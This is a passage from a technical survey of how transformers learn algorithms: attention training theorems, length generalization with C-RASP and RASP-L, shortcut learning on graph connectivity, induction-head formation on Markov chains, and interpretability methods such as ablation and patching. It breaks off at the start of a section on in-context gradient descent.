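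In the proof, α rises quickly to nearly 1 and then stays between that level and a ceiling that depends on the best scale, which keeps C growing throughout. C grows fast until each listed token has a weight on the order of 1/q, then more slowly because the gradient shrinks with the stray weight. The theorem guarantees a loss below ε after on the order of N²d/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate. Once α is close to 1, the loss is proportional to the square of the stray weight, so cutting the loss tenfold takes about ten times as many steps and widens the gap by only about 1.15. The gap never stops growing, and no finite run reaches perfect selection.

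The short random-sign codes of the hand-built head complicate the argument, because some pairs of codes overlap more than others, so the positions are no longer interchangeable. Wang and colleagues restore the symmetry by drawing new codes during training and analysing the network's average output over all suitable draws. Flipping the sign of the same entry in every code, or swapping the same two entries in every code, gives an equally likely draw with the same scores. The average gradient for the position part of W is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and that part of W stays a multiple C of the identity. The score is then C times the dot product of the query code and the position code. This is the hand-built head with C as its multiplier, and the vectors have the same length, of order d + q log N. After training, any single suitable set of codes works.

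The theorem depends on these conditions:

- Gradient descent uses the exact expected loss, as if it had unlimited data, so the theorem gives no number of training examples.
- A single matrix W replaces the separate query and key matrices, which changes the path that training takes.
- The number of listed positions, q, stays constant as the sequence length grows.
- The position codes are random and change during training. Wang and colleagues leave the analysis of fixed short codes as an open problem.
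- Both matrices start at exactly zero.
- The input already contains the finished query code, which is the hardest part of the original construction.

### The experiment and longer sequences

Wang and colleagues also trained the head on sequences of 200 tokens with q = 3, five data entries per token and codes of 170 entries. They trained every entry of W and V and drew fresh data at each step. One version got new codes at every step, while the other had a fixed set of 400 codes and used only the first 200 in training. They tested both on sequences of 250, 300, 350 and 400 tokens.

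Both versions learned the task at the training length. On the longer sequences, the loss fell to nearly zero after about 10,000 steps with changing codes, but never fell below 0.15 with fixed codes. (Always returning zero would give a loss of 0.83.) With fixed codes, W only has to work for the 200 codes used in training, so it may not work for the other 200. The results were similar with random starting weights and with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

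Training was much faster than the theorem guarantees. The theorem applies to this network only at learning rates up to about 0.14, and the experiment used 1. At a rate of 0.14 and a target loss of 0.01, the theorem's bound of N²d/(ηε) steps is about 140 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For the version with changing codes, another theorem bounds the loss on sequences longer than those used in training. If the loss is at most ε at the training length N₁, then at a longer length N₂ it is at most on the order of ε·(N₂/N₁)², provided the codes are long enough to stay nearly perpendicular at that length. The bound follows from the score-gap formula because, with a fixed gap, the stray weight grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and the loss grows with the square of the stray weight. The trained head therefore generalizes to moderately longer sequences, but it has the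 same dispersion problem as any head with fixed weights.

### Selecting one token by maximum margin

Gaussian data and random lists make the symmetry argument possible, but real data have no such symmetry. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows arbitrary tokens but analyses a simpler problem. Each training input is a set of tokens with a label of +1 or −1. A single trainable query p scores the tokens' keys, and a fixed vector v turns the weighted average of the tokens into a prediction. A token's rating is the label times the dot product of v and the token, and it measures how strongly the token supports the correct answer. The best outcome is for attention to put all its weight on the token with the highest rating.

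No finite query p selects a single token perfectly, so under suitable conditions p keeps growing longer and points in the max-margin direction. This is the direction that gives the chosen token the widest score gap for a query of a given length. A support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of points, also looks for the widest possible gap.

Consider an input with three tokens:

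| Token | Key | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 2 |

The shortest query for which token C's score exceeds both others by at least 1 is (−½, ½), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. If gradient descent selects C, the query grows in this direction.

Gradient descent may select B instead. If the query starts at (3, 0), token B has 95 percent of the weight, A has 4.7 percent and C has 0.2 percent. Moving weight from A to B improves the prediction, and this dominates the gradient because A has about twenty times the weight of C. The next step makes the query longer in almost the same direction, which shrinks C's weight further. Tarzanagh and colleagues call a token such as B locally optimal because it has a higher rating than its closest competitors for that query direction. They prove that gradient descent converges to the corresponding max-margin direction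 if the query starts long enough and close enough to that direction.

The guarantee of reaching the best token from any starting point is much narrower, because it requires a single training input in which all the other tokens have the same rating. The example above doesn't qualify because A and B have different ratings. The paper also shows that the guarantee does not hold in general for more than one input.

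For training v and p together, the theorems describe the best solutions under limits on the two vectors' lengths, as those limits are relaxed. These solutions often indicate where gradient descent goes, but Tarzanagh and colleagues leave a proof of this open. They also assume that selecting the designated tokens separates the labels by the widest margin, and that mixing in any other token reduces it.

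The main theorems cover attention that selects one token per input, whereas sparse averaging needs q tokens with equal scores. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the symmetry of the data keeps those scores equal, but the max-margin argument does not guarantee this for general data.

### Learning a fixed set of positions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, extend the symmetry argument to a family of tasks in which a teacher network generates the correct outputs. For each output position, the teacher averages K input vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix and may then apply a simple nonlinear function. The family includes a convolutional layer with average pooling, a standard part of image-recognition networks. The student is a one-layer transformer whose attention scores depend only on positions.

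Training again starts from zero, and three growing numbers describe its progress. The student recovers both the teacher's attention weights and its value matrix. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the unavoidable noise, falls in proportion to KD⁴/(ηT), where D is the sequence length, η the learning rate and T the number of steps. A matching lower bound proves that gradient descent cannot converge faster in the same setting. Reaching the same excess loss with sequences twice as long therefore takes 16 times as many steps at the same learning rate, or about 90 times as many when the learning rate shrinks with D as the theorem requires.

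Unlike in Wang and colleagues' theorem, the chosen positions here are the same in every input and the input does not name them, so the network stores them in its weights. It would have to be retrained to average a different set.

In an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the data limited what training could recover. The teacher was the first layer of a small convolutional network, and the student learned most of its attention pattern. It did not learn to attend to the top and bottom rows of image patches, which are almost always blank. Attention to a blank patch has hardly any effect on the loss, so the gradient does little to make the student match the teacher there.

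### C-RASP and length generalization

The theorems above cover one layer and a narrow set of tasks. Another approach covers many tasks and any number of layers, but it studies an idealised learner instead of gradient descent. It relies on C-RASP, a restricted variant of the RASP language in which programs move information between positions only by counting.

A C-RASP program is a list of operations, each of which computes a true-or-false value or a whole number at every position. The program can:

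- check which token is at the current position;
- combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not";
- count the positions up to the current one at which an earlier result was true;
- add, subtract and compare counts, or choose between two counts depending on a condition.

An extended version also allows periodic checks, such as whether a position is even, and counts limited to nearby positions, such as the previous one. The program accepts a string if its last true-or-false operation returns true at the last position.

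To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It marks every position with more closing than opening brackets and counts these violations. It accepts if there are no violations and the two bracket counts are equal at the end. On the string `())(`, it computes:

| Position | Token | Opening so far | Closing so far | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
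| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bracket counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at position 3. Uniform attention heads can compute these counts as fractions, and the feed-forward part can compare them.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the following learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs on every task that has a program in the extended version of C-RASP. For each context length n, it considers the transformers that give the right output on all inputs up to length n/2 and picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes and ranks of the weight matrices, and a term that discourages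 attention between distant positions based on their position codes alone. For every n from some length N₀ onwards, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

The proof uses a counting argument. A C-RASP program translates into a transformer-like network that works at every length with the same limited precision, so the lowest penalty stays within a fixed bound. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty within that bound. Each wrong one fails on some string, and once the training inputs include such a string for every wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms remain. For the bracket task, an algorithm that cannot count beyond 40 is ruled out once the training data include a string with 41 open brackets.

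The network has two features that ordinary transformers usually lack. It multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts dispersion. It must also use position codes in a way that depends only on the distance between positions, so that the same algorithm works anywhere in the context.

Some simple tasks have no such program, including parity and deciding whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*. Huang and colleagues rule out others with a communication argument. If Alice has the first half of the input and Bob the second, a network of the required kind lets Bob compute everything in his half from a message of order log N bits. Copying an arbitrary string needs a far longer message, so it has no such program. Copying does work if every symbol occurs only once, because an induction head can then find the right place.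 The argument also rules out lookup by position, because if Bob's half can refer to any position in Alice's half, her message has to contain all of her data. The theorem therefore does not cover sparse averaging, and the length guarantee for that task comes only from Wang and colleagues' specialised proof.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with gradient descent on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The networks generalized on the 13 of 17 formal languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. This agreement is notable because the theorem is not about gradient descent. However, the researchers chose training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 tokens, so the test shows whether a good setting exists, not how a typical one performs. Other researchers have tested C-RASP predictions on large language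 models.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem does not give a value for N₀. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute one in general, even for C-RASP programs of depth two with an upper limit on their size.

If a computable bound on string length existed, one could decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. In particular, one could decide whether a program accepts any string at all. Yang and colleagues show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve a given equation in whole numbers, and that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for all such equations. The bound therefore cannot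 be computable.

This is a worst-case result, and restricted classes do have bounds. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that training strings of length T^{O(K)} suffice for a class of two-layer programs with K heads and constants of size at most T. Yang and colleagues also show that strings of length exponential in the program's size are always sufficient, and sometimes necessary, for a fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed precision throughout.

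### A learner that guesses weights

Huang and colleagues' learner sees every input up to a given length, so their theorem does not show how many examples are needed. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, give such a number for a learner called guess and check. It picks every weight at random from Q allowed values, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats this until the network gets every example right.

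Suppose a small hand-built transformer computes the target function. A larger network computes it too if a certain number M of its weights have the right values, including zeros that keep the unused parts from interfering. All other weights can take any value. A random guess therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/Qᴹ. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes N random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Once N is large enough, correct guesses are much more common than lucky ones among the networks that pass. The resulting condition is

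N ≥ (M·ln Q + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

For a C-RASP program, M grows in proportion to the larger network's depth times its width, while the network's total number of weights grows with depth times width squared. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the example of a bracket-matching program with seven operations and nine variables. If the larger network has 12 layers and vectors of 100 entries, and a small constant in the construction is set to 2, their formula gives M ≈ 94,000. The network has about 720,000 weights if its feed-forward part is equally wide. At 16 bits per weight and ε = 0.01, the condition requires about 105 million examples. There are about 67 million bracket strings of up to 25 characters, so for short strings the bound exceeds the number of possible inputs. The bound is more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows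 with network size.

The learner is also impossible to run. In this example, its guaranteed chance of success per guess is one in a number with more than 450,000 digits. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues study this learner because earlier work suggests that gradient descent also tends to find solutions that occupy a large share of the space of possible weights. They report no experiments, and no one has proved that the sample bound also holds for gradient descent on transformers.

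The bound also assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution, so it does not cover longer strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combines the two questions for fixed-precision transformers without position codes. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that moves through a limited number of states and never returns to one it has left. Two different transformers must therefore disagree on some string no longer than a threshold C, which depends on their sizes. For random strings of length up to K over an alphabet of s letters, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of at least C successes in K random draws, where each draw succeeds with probability 1/s.

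With two letters and C = 10, this probability is 1/1,024 for K = 10, about 0.59 for K = 20 and about 0.98 for K = 30. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the required number of examples about 600-fold, but the next ten tokens help little. Below the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples. Henry and colleagues found support for this trade-off in experiments that tested networks on strings five times as long as the training strings. The threshold can be very large, since one of their two bounds on it grows exponentially with the head dimension and the other grows exponentially with the number of layers plus the number of letters.

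### When the data favour a shortcut

A network may be able to express the right algorithm, receive plenty of data and still learn something else. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* how this happens on one task. The network receives a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and has to decide for every pair whether a chain of links connects them.

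The input is a table with a 1 for every linked pair and for every node paired with itself, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying three copies of this table gives a positive number exactly where two nodes are at most three links apart. One attention layer can perform this multiplication, because queries, keys and values each contribute one copy. The next layer multiplies three copies of the result and reaches nine links. With L layers, the network is correct on every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for their simplified transformer, which has no negative weights, replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and appends each layer's output to its input. For any choice of weights, this transformer fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. The limit depends on the distance between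 nodes, not their number, so a very large graph may be within the limit if its nodes are close together.

In a first experiment, ordinary two-layer transformers were trained on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each pair had an 8 percent chance of a link. They were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they got almost none completely right. The longest distance in such a chain is nine, so the multiplication algorithm would have solved every one.

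For the simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. If the weights treat all nodes alike, each weight matrix is the sum of two parts. One part performs the multiplication algorithm. The other uses only each node's degree, its number of links, and predicts that two nodes are connected when both have a high degree. This is often right in a random graph, where well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate groups of ten fully linked nodes, because all the nodes have a high degree.

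Training at first strengthens both the multiplication algorithm and the degree shortcut, since both help with easy pairs. After that, the balance between them depends on two kinds of graph. On graphs with unconnected parts, the shortcut increases the loss by predicting connections that do not exist. On connected graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ, only the shortcut can reduce the loss on distant pairs, because the multiplication algorithm cannot reach them. By the theorem, the shortcut's weights go to zero if the first effect outweighs the second. The theorem assumes the exact expected loss, non-negative weights and weights that treat all nodes alike, but trained networks came close to this last condition without being forced to.

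The remedy is to remove training graphs whose diameter exceeds the network's limit. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9 did generalize to the two-chain graphs. Too strict a restriction can also hurt generalization. One-layer networks, whose limit is 3, did best when the training data included graphs of exactly that diameter, and generalized poorly without them. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

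## Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch

The theorems on training cover simplified networks or idealised learners. Researchers have also trained small but fairly ordinary transformers on tasks that a hand-built transformer is known to solve, and compared the trained networks with the hand-built ones.

### Sparse averaging from 1,000 examples

Sanford and colleagues trained three kinds of network on sequences of 20 tokens, in which every position has to average three listed positions. Each token held a data vector with four entries, its own seven-entry position code and the codes of the three positions on its list. This is easier than the task in their theorem, where the network receives position numbers and has to turn them into codes itself. The networks were:

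- a single attention head with vectors of 100 entries;
- a fully connected network that reads the whole sequence as one vector and has a hidden layer of 256 units;
- a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a memory of 800 numbers per layer.

All three networks trained on the same 1,000 sequences, but only the attention head did well on new ones. This held across several variations of the set-up. The paper describes the result as attention learning the task with "vastly fewer samples", but the experiment used only one training-set size, so it does not show how many examples each network needs or whether the other two would do as well with more data.

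The impossibility theorems do not explain the failures, because for this task they require a first layer of at least 40 units and a memory of about 10 bits, and both networks had far more. Weight sharing is a more likely cause. Attention applies the same matrices at every position, so each sequence gives it 20 examples of the same operation. If the lists of three positions are random, the head trains on each of the 1,140 possible lists about 18 times in 1,000 sequences. The fully connected network has separate output weights for each position, and the weights for any one position train on only about 58 percent of the lists in the same 1,000 sequences. A standard LSTM has a different handicap, which is that it reads from left to right, so at early positions it has not yet read much of the data it is supposed to average.

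Sanford and colleagues also plotted the head's attention weights before training, after 1,000 steps and after 40,000 steps. The trained weights came to resemble the constructed ones, which put a third of the weight on each listed position. They compared them by eye, on the training sequences with the lowest, median and highest loss. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data vectors are random and a head that copies them can be accurate only if its attention weights are roughly right. The plots do not show whether the keys and queries behind those weights resemble the constructed codes.

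### Which algorithms carry over to longer inputs

In the sparse averaging experiments, the test sequences had the same length as the training sequences. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) asked when a transformer also works on inputs longer than its training sequences. They proposed that it tends to do so if a short RASP-L program solves the task.

RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, meant to contain only what transformers learn easily. It uses only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. This rule exists because position codes learned on 20 tokens may not support such arithmetic on 50. Programs use causal masking, as decoders do. `aggregate` can return the mean, minimum or maximum of the selected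 values.

The conjecture has three conditions. One program must solve the task at every length, it must be short in RASP-L, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere. To test it, Zhou and colleagues trained decoders on inputs of every length up to a maximum and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right:

| Task | Example | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
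|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | yes | trained up to 60 or more: nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Most frequent token | a b b c b a c b > b | yes | trained up to 10: median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy, all tokens different | a c d b > a c d b | yes | trained up to 40: perfect at 50 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | yes | trained up to 35 or more: strong at 50 |
| Copy, only two symbols | a a b a > a a b a | no | fails |
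| Addition | 54 + 37 > 91 | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 0 > even | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ only in their alphabets. If every token occurs once, an induction head can do the copying. With two symbols, the current token matches many places, so the network has to calculate the right position. The condition on data also mattered, since networks did not generalize at all on the counting task when every training sequence had the same length.

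Seven tasks are a small sample, and the researchers counted a task as hard if they could not write a short program for it, which does not prove that none exists. Their stronger evidence comes from rewriting the hard tasks so that a short program does exist. They put a matching letter in front of each digit, so that the network could find digits by content instead of by position. They also had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first. The sum 54 + 37 becomes *a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9*. Most networks trained on inputs longer than 40 added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the letters but the usual digit order, networks generalized only on random sums, which rarely have long carries, until the training data included many long carries.

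Parity became learnable in a similar way, when the network wrote down the running parity at each 1. Every run trained on lengths up to 40 then had perfect accuracy at length 50. Intermediate steps can also lower accuracy, as they did when Zhou and colleagues had networks find the most frequent token through steps that themselves lack a short program.

In another test, the target was 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a network could ignore them and still fit the data. Zhou and colleagues then tested the network on inputs where any 0s were among those five bits, and it was 100 percent accurate. A program that looks for a 0 anywhere is shorter than one that looks only at the first 15 bits.

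Later work supports the main idea but limits its use. Huang and colleagues' theorem on C-RASP makes the idea precise for an idealised learner, and C-RASP leads to the same predictions for parity and both kinds of copying. Altabaa and colleagues' comparison of seven theories suggests treating predictions that a task is easy with more caution than predictions that it is hard. The condition on data is the hardest to apply, because Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in advance how much variety is enough, and a later result shows that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length in general. In the graph-connectivity study, data that looked varied still favoured a shortcut.

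### Induction heads form in stages

The conjecture is about the end of training, whereas *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) tracks networks during training. The networks were two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers, and each training sequence came from a new Markov chain with two or three states and random transition probabilities.

At first the two-layer network gave every state the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly, and the predictions matched the frequencies of single tokens in the context. After a long plateau, a second sudden drop brought the network close to the optimal prediction, which uses the frequencies of token pairs. By then the attention weights in both layers matched the hand-built induction head. The second drop never occurred in one-layer networks.

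To test whether the single-token solution helps or hinders learning the final one, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose single-token frequencies carry no information. These networks learned much faster, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the single-token solution delays learning the final one.

A minimal model shows why the two layers do not improve together. It keeps only a matrix W, which compares the current state with earlier ones, and a list v, which sets how far back the first layer attends. The hand-built solution sets W to the identity matrix and puts all of v's weight on one step back. If both start out uniform, the first training step raises the diagonal entries of W about four times as much as the others, but it shifts v mostly towards the current token instead of one step back. The entry for one step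 back becomes the largest in v only at the second step, because it is useful only once W has begun to match equal states. While W is still nearly uniform, the model counts single tokens.

Unlike in the construction, the trained first layer also gives some weight to looking three or five steps back, though only one step back is useful. With two states, this happens because a token's influence on the one j steps later is proportional to λʲ, where λ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the chain. Looking j steps back therefore helps predict the next token roughly in proportion to the average of λʲ⁺¹ over all chains. Positive and negative values of λ are equally common, so odd powers largely cancel. The average is 1/6 for one step back, about zero for two and 1/15 for three. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the full transformers shortly before the second drop.

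Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain the length of the plateau. They reduced the network to a few parameters and found that two govern the transition: δ, the strength of attention to the previous token, and β, the strength of the match in the second layer. On the plateau both are near zero, and neither helps much without the other, so the loss is almost flat. Two weak statistical effects tilt it in the right direction. One is that the next state is slightly more likely than usual to equal the state before the current one. With ten states, this adds only about 0.08 to the sum of the return probabilities over all states, and its effect on the gradient shrinks in proportion to the sequence length.

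The theory predicts that without this correlation, δ should grow with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it. Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last token, and δ grew as predicted. The time to the second drop also scaled as predicted, in proportion to N/log N for sequences of length N, when the networks trained only on the final prediction. The theory does not cover more sophisticated optimisers or position codes.

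For chains in which the next token depends on the last two, Edelman and colleagues' networks with three heads per layer passed through four stages, first predicting uniformly, then using the statistics of single tokens, pairs and triples in turn. Networks with one head per layer did no better than pairs. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) later contradicted this in *Transformers on Markov data*. They found that one head per layer and a fixed number of layers are enough for low test loss, even as the next token depends on more previous tokens, provided that training lasts long enough. Because the plateaus are so long, a network that seems to have failed may only need more training.

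### A proof with D + 2 layers and networks with two

In natural text, the number of earlier tokens that matter varies. *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) studies chains in which the next token depends on up to D earlier tokens, and the tokens themselves determine how many matter. The network has to infer this rule from the context.

Context-tree weighting, a classical method from data compression, gives the optimal prediction for a certain family of such chains. It makes one prediction for each possible number of relevant tokens and blends them. The sequence *a b a c a b a* gives these predictions if we add ½ to every count:

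| Relevant tokens | Matches in the sequence | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all 7 tokens | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| *a* | 3 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| *b a* | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The weights of the blend depend on how well each context length explains the sequence so far, so computing them requires actual counts. Attention produces only fractions, which are the same for one success in one case as for a hundred in a hundred. The construction recovers the counts using the fraction of a token's occurrences that follow a particular token. Half of the first six tokens are *a*, and a third of those follow a *b*, so *b a* has occurred 6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1 time.

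The first layer of the construction copies the last D tokens to each position, and the second collects the frequencies for every possible number of relevant tokens. The next D layers compute the weights recursively, starting from the longest context and dropping one token at a time, so the proof uses D + 2 layers.

Trained networks needed fewer layers than the construction. In tests with D = 5, for which the construction has seven layers, one layer failed but two came close to the optimum. Adding more layers brought small gains up to four layers and none beyond that. Networks without feed-forward parts did poorly. On chains outside the family for which context-tree weighting is optimal, trained transformers could beat it, since training adapts the blend of predictions to the data.

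Zhou and colleagues suspected that a feed-forward part could approximate the weights directly from the second layer's frequencies and counts. To test this, they built the first two attention layers by hand and trained only what came after them. This hybrid did about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and removing the count information made it somewhat worse, though the differences were small. The hybrid shows that such a solution works, but they leave open whether gradient descent finds either construction.

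D + 2 is not a lower bound, because the same paper describes an exact two-layer alternative with roughly one head for every possible context. That is feasible for a vocabulary of a few letters, but a vocabulary of 50,000 and contexts of ten tokens would need about 10⁴⁷ heads. Adding depth or accepting an approximation can avoid the need for so many heads.

Depth does matter on other data. *The LZ78 Source* (2025) trained transformers on sequences with many long-range dependencies, generated by a random source based on a compression algorithm. One layer did about as well as a predictor that uses one previous token, two layers matched a predictor that uses three to five, and three layers matched a predictor that uses about eleven. Performance kept improving up to four layers. A task with five relevant tokens and a small alphabet is probably too easy to reveal the need for depth.

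### How the training data decide which circuit forms

In these experiments every sequence came from a new chain, so memorising chains did not help. Gibson and colleagues instead drew K ten-state chains before training and used only those. Their two-layer networks, which now had feed-forward parts, could predict well by estimating the transition frequencies from the context with an induction head, which works on any chain. Alternatively, they could recognise which of the K chains had produced the sequence and recall its transition probabilities from the weights. Recognition needs a shorter context but fails on new chains.

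| Number of training chains K | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | It recognises the training chains and never forms an induction head |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | It forms an induction head, then drifts towards recognition if training continues |
| above about 7,000 | It keeps the induction head |

The recognition circuit averages over tokens without selecting among them. The first layer and its feed-forward part turn each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average, which the paper calls a task vector, indicates the chain. The last feed-forward part combines it with the current token to make the prediction.

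The threshold of 94 depends on how quickly the network learns each circuit, the induction head or memorisation. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random initialisation either formed an induction head quickly or never did. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the gradient, and the other stops improving. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The architecture can express both circuits on either side of the threshold, so expressivity cannot predict which one forms.

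The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because a network of fixed size can store only a limited number of chains. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how memorisation time grows with K, so a network trained with K above 7,000 might still memorise eventually. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports thresholds in network size and training set size above which transformers estimate from the context instead of memorising.

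### A trivial task that networks fail to learn

In the cases so far, training found a good solution, but Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, describe a task where it often finds none. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated throughout. The network only has to repeat the current token, which does not require attention.

They prove that a transformer can do this for a vocabulary of any size V, as long as its vectors have at least two entries. With the 576 entries they used, the weights don't need to be extreme. By the bound on random sign codes, 131,072 symbols can have codes whose overlaps stay below 0.29. If the output layer scores each symbol by how much its code overlaps with the current symbol's code, multiplying the scores by about 23 gives the right symbol 99 percent of the probability.

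Godey and Artzi trained transformers with 106 million non-embedding weights on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072. With small vocabularies, training worked at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew, training became more sensitive to the learning rate, and at the largest sizes none of the rates they tried worked. In a sample, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its symbol correctly, while the model with 131,072 soon switched to other symbols and sometimes repeated those for a few steps.

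Their explanation concerns the output layer, where the training signal has one entry per symbol but must pass back to the earlier layers through a vector of 576 entries. In existing language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, 95 to 99 percent of the signal's norm lies in directions that this step discards. Most layers therefore receive a heavily distorted signal, regardless of what the network could express.

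SpamLang does not completely isolate this cause, because the total amount of data was fixed. Each symbol occurs about 40,000 times on average with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest, and those occurrences come in solid blocks. If sequences had 512 tokens, for instance, there would be about 80,000 sequences, and more than half of the 131,072 symbols would never appear. Godey and Artzi avoided this problem in a separate experiment on ordinary text, where they varied only the width of the passage to the output layer and kept the vocabulary, data and transformer layers the same. The widest version, with 4,096 entries, needed about a sixteenth of the training data to reach the final loss of the narrowest, with 32. But a narrow passage also restricts which predictions the network can express, so the training signal may not explain the whole gap.

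### Testing whether a network uses the constructed algorithm

Similar outputs are weak evidence that two networks use the same algorithm. On a long sequence from one of the K training chains, a network that recognises the chain and one that counts transitions make nearly the same predictions, so they can be distinguished only on new chains. Longer inputs can also reveal differences between networks that agree at the training length. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), a large transformer and a large LSTM both matched context-tree weighting at the lengths they had trained on, but only the LSTM still did so on longer sequences. Even networks that agree on every input could use different algorithms, as the two counting strategies in Behrens and colleagues' study show.

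Attention maps are the most common next step. For two positions in the context-tree study, Zhou and colleagues marked every earlier place where the last three tokens had occurred. One head attended to exactly those places, though with unequal weights. D'Angelo and colleagues found the same attention patterns in trained networks as in their three-layer construction for choosing a lag. But a map shows only where a head attends, not what information it copies or whether later layers use it. Maps can also mislead about when a layer learned something. Edelman and colleagues point out that the second layer's map may change dramatically in training while its weights stay almost the same, because the map also depends on the first layer's output.

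Direct comparison of weights works in very small models, such as the one with only W and v, where the trained W is close to diagonal. In ordinary transformers the individual matrices are not comparable, because doubling all queries and halving all keys changes no score, and neither does applying any invertible transformation to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys. One can instead compare the resulting scores, or train a model whose symmetries leave few parameters, as Gibson and colleagues did.

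**Ablation** tests whether the network depends on a component. Gibson and colleagues took the connections between parts of their network one at a time, replaced the vector on each with its average over many inputs, and measured how much the predictions changed. In networks that predicted like an induction head, they found the expected two steps, but the queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first feed-forward part, which the construction does not need. The trained circuit therefore follows the same general algorithm as the construction but implements it differently. Removing connections one at a time can miss a component that has a backup, so it helps to test whether the traced circuit works alone. After minor adjustments, networks restricted to this circuit kept much of their performance.

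**Patching** tests what an internal vector represents by moving it from one input to another. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network read a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted with B's transition probabilities. This is much more specific evidence than an ablation gives, since damage to almost any important part would make predictions worse. Only a vector that identifies the chain would make them follow B.

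Such interventions are easiest in small networks. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Olsson and colleagues gave causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small attention-only transformers, but correlational evidence in larger models.

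## The dispute over gradient descent in context

A network can read a prompt containing example pairs (x, y) and a new input, then predict the new input's label without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. One construction proves that attention can do this by using gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples. Researchers have since studied the construction in small trained networks and in a language model, but they disagree about whether language models do anything similar.

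### One gradient step as an attention head

Suppose the small model is linear, so that it predicts w·x, and its loss is ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². At w = 0, the gradient of this loss is −Σyᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

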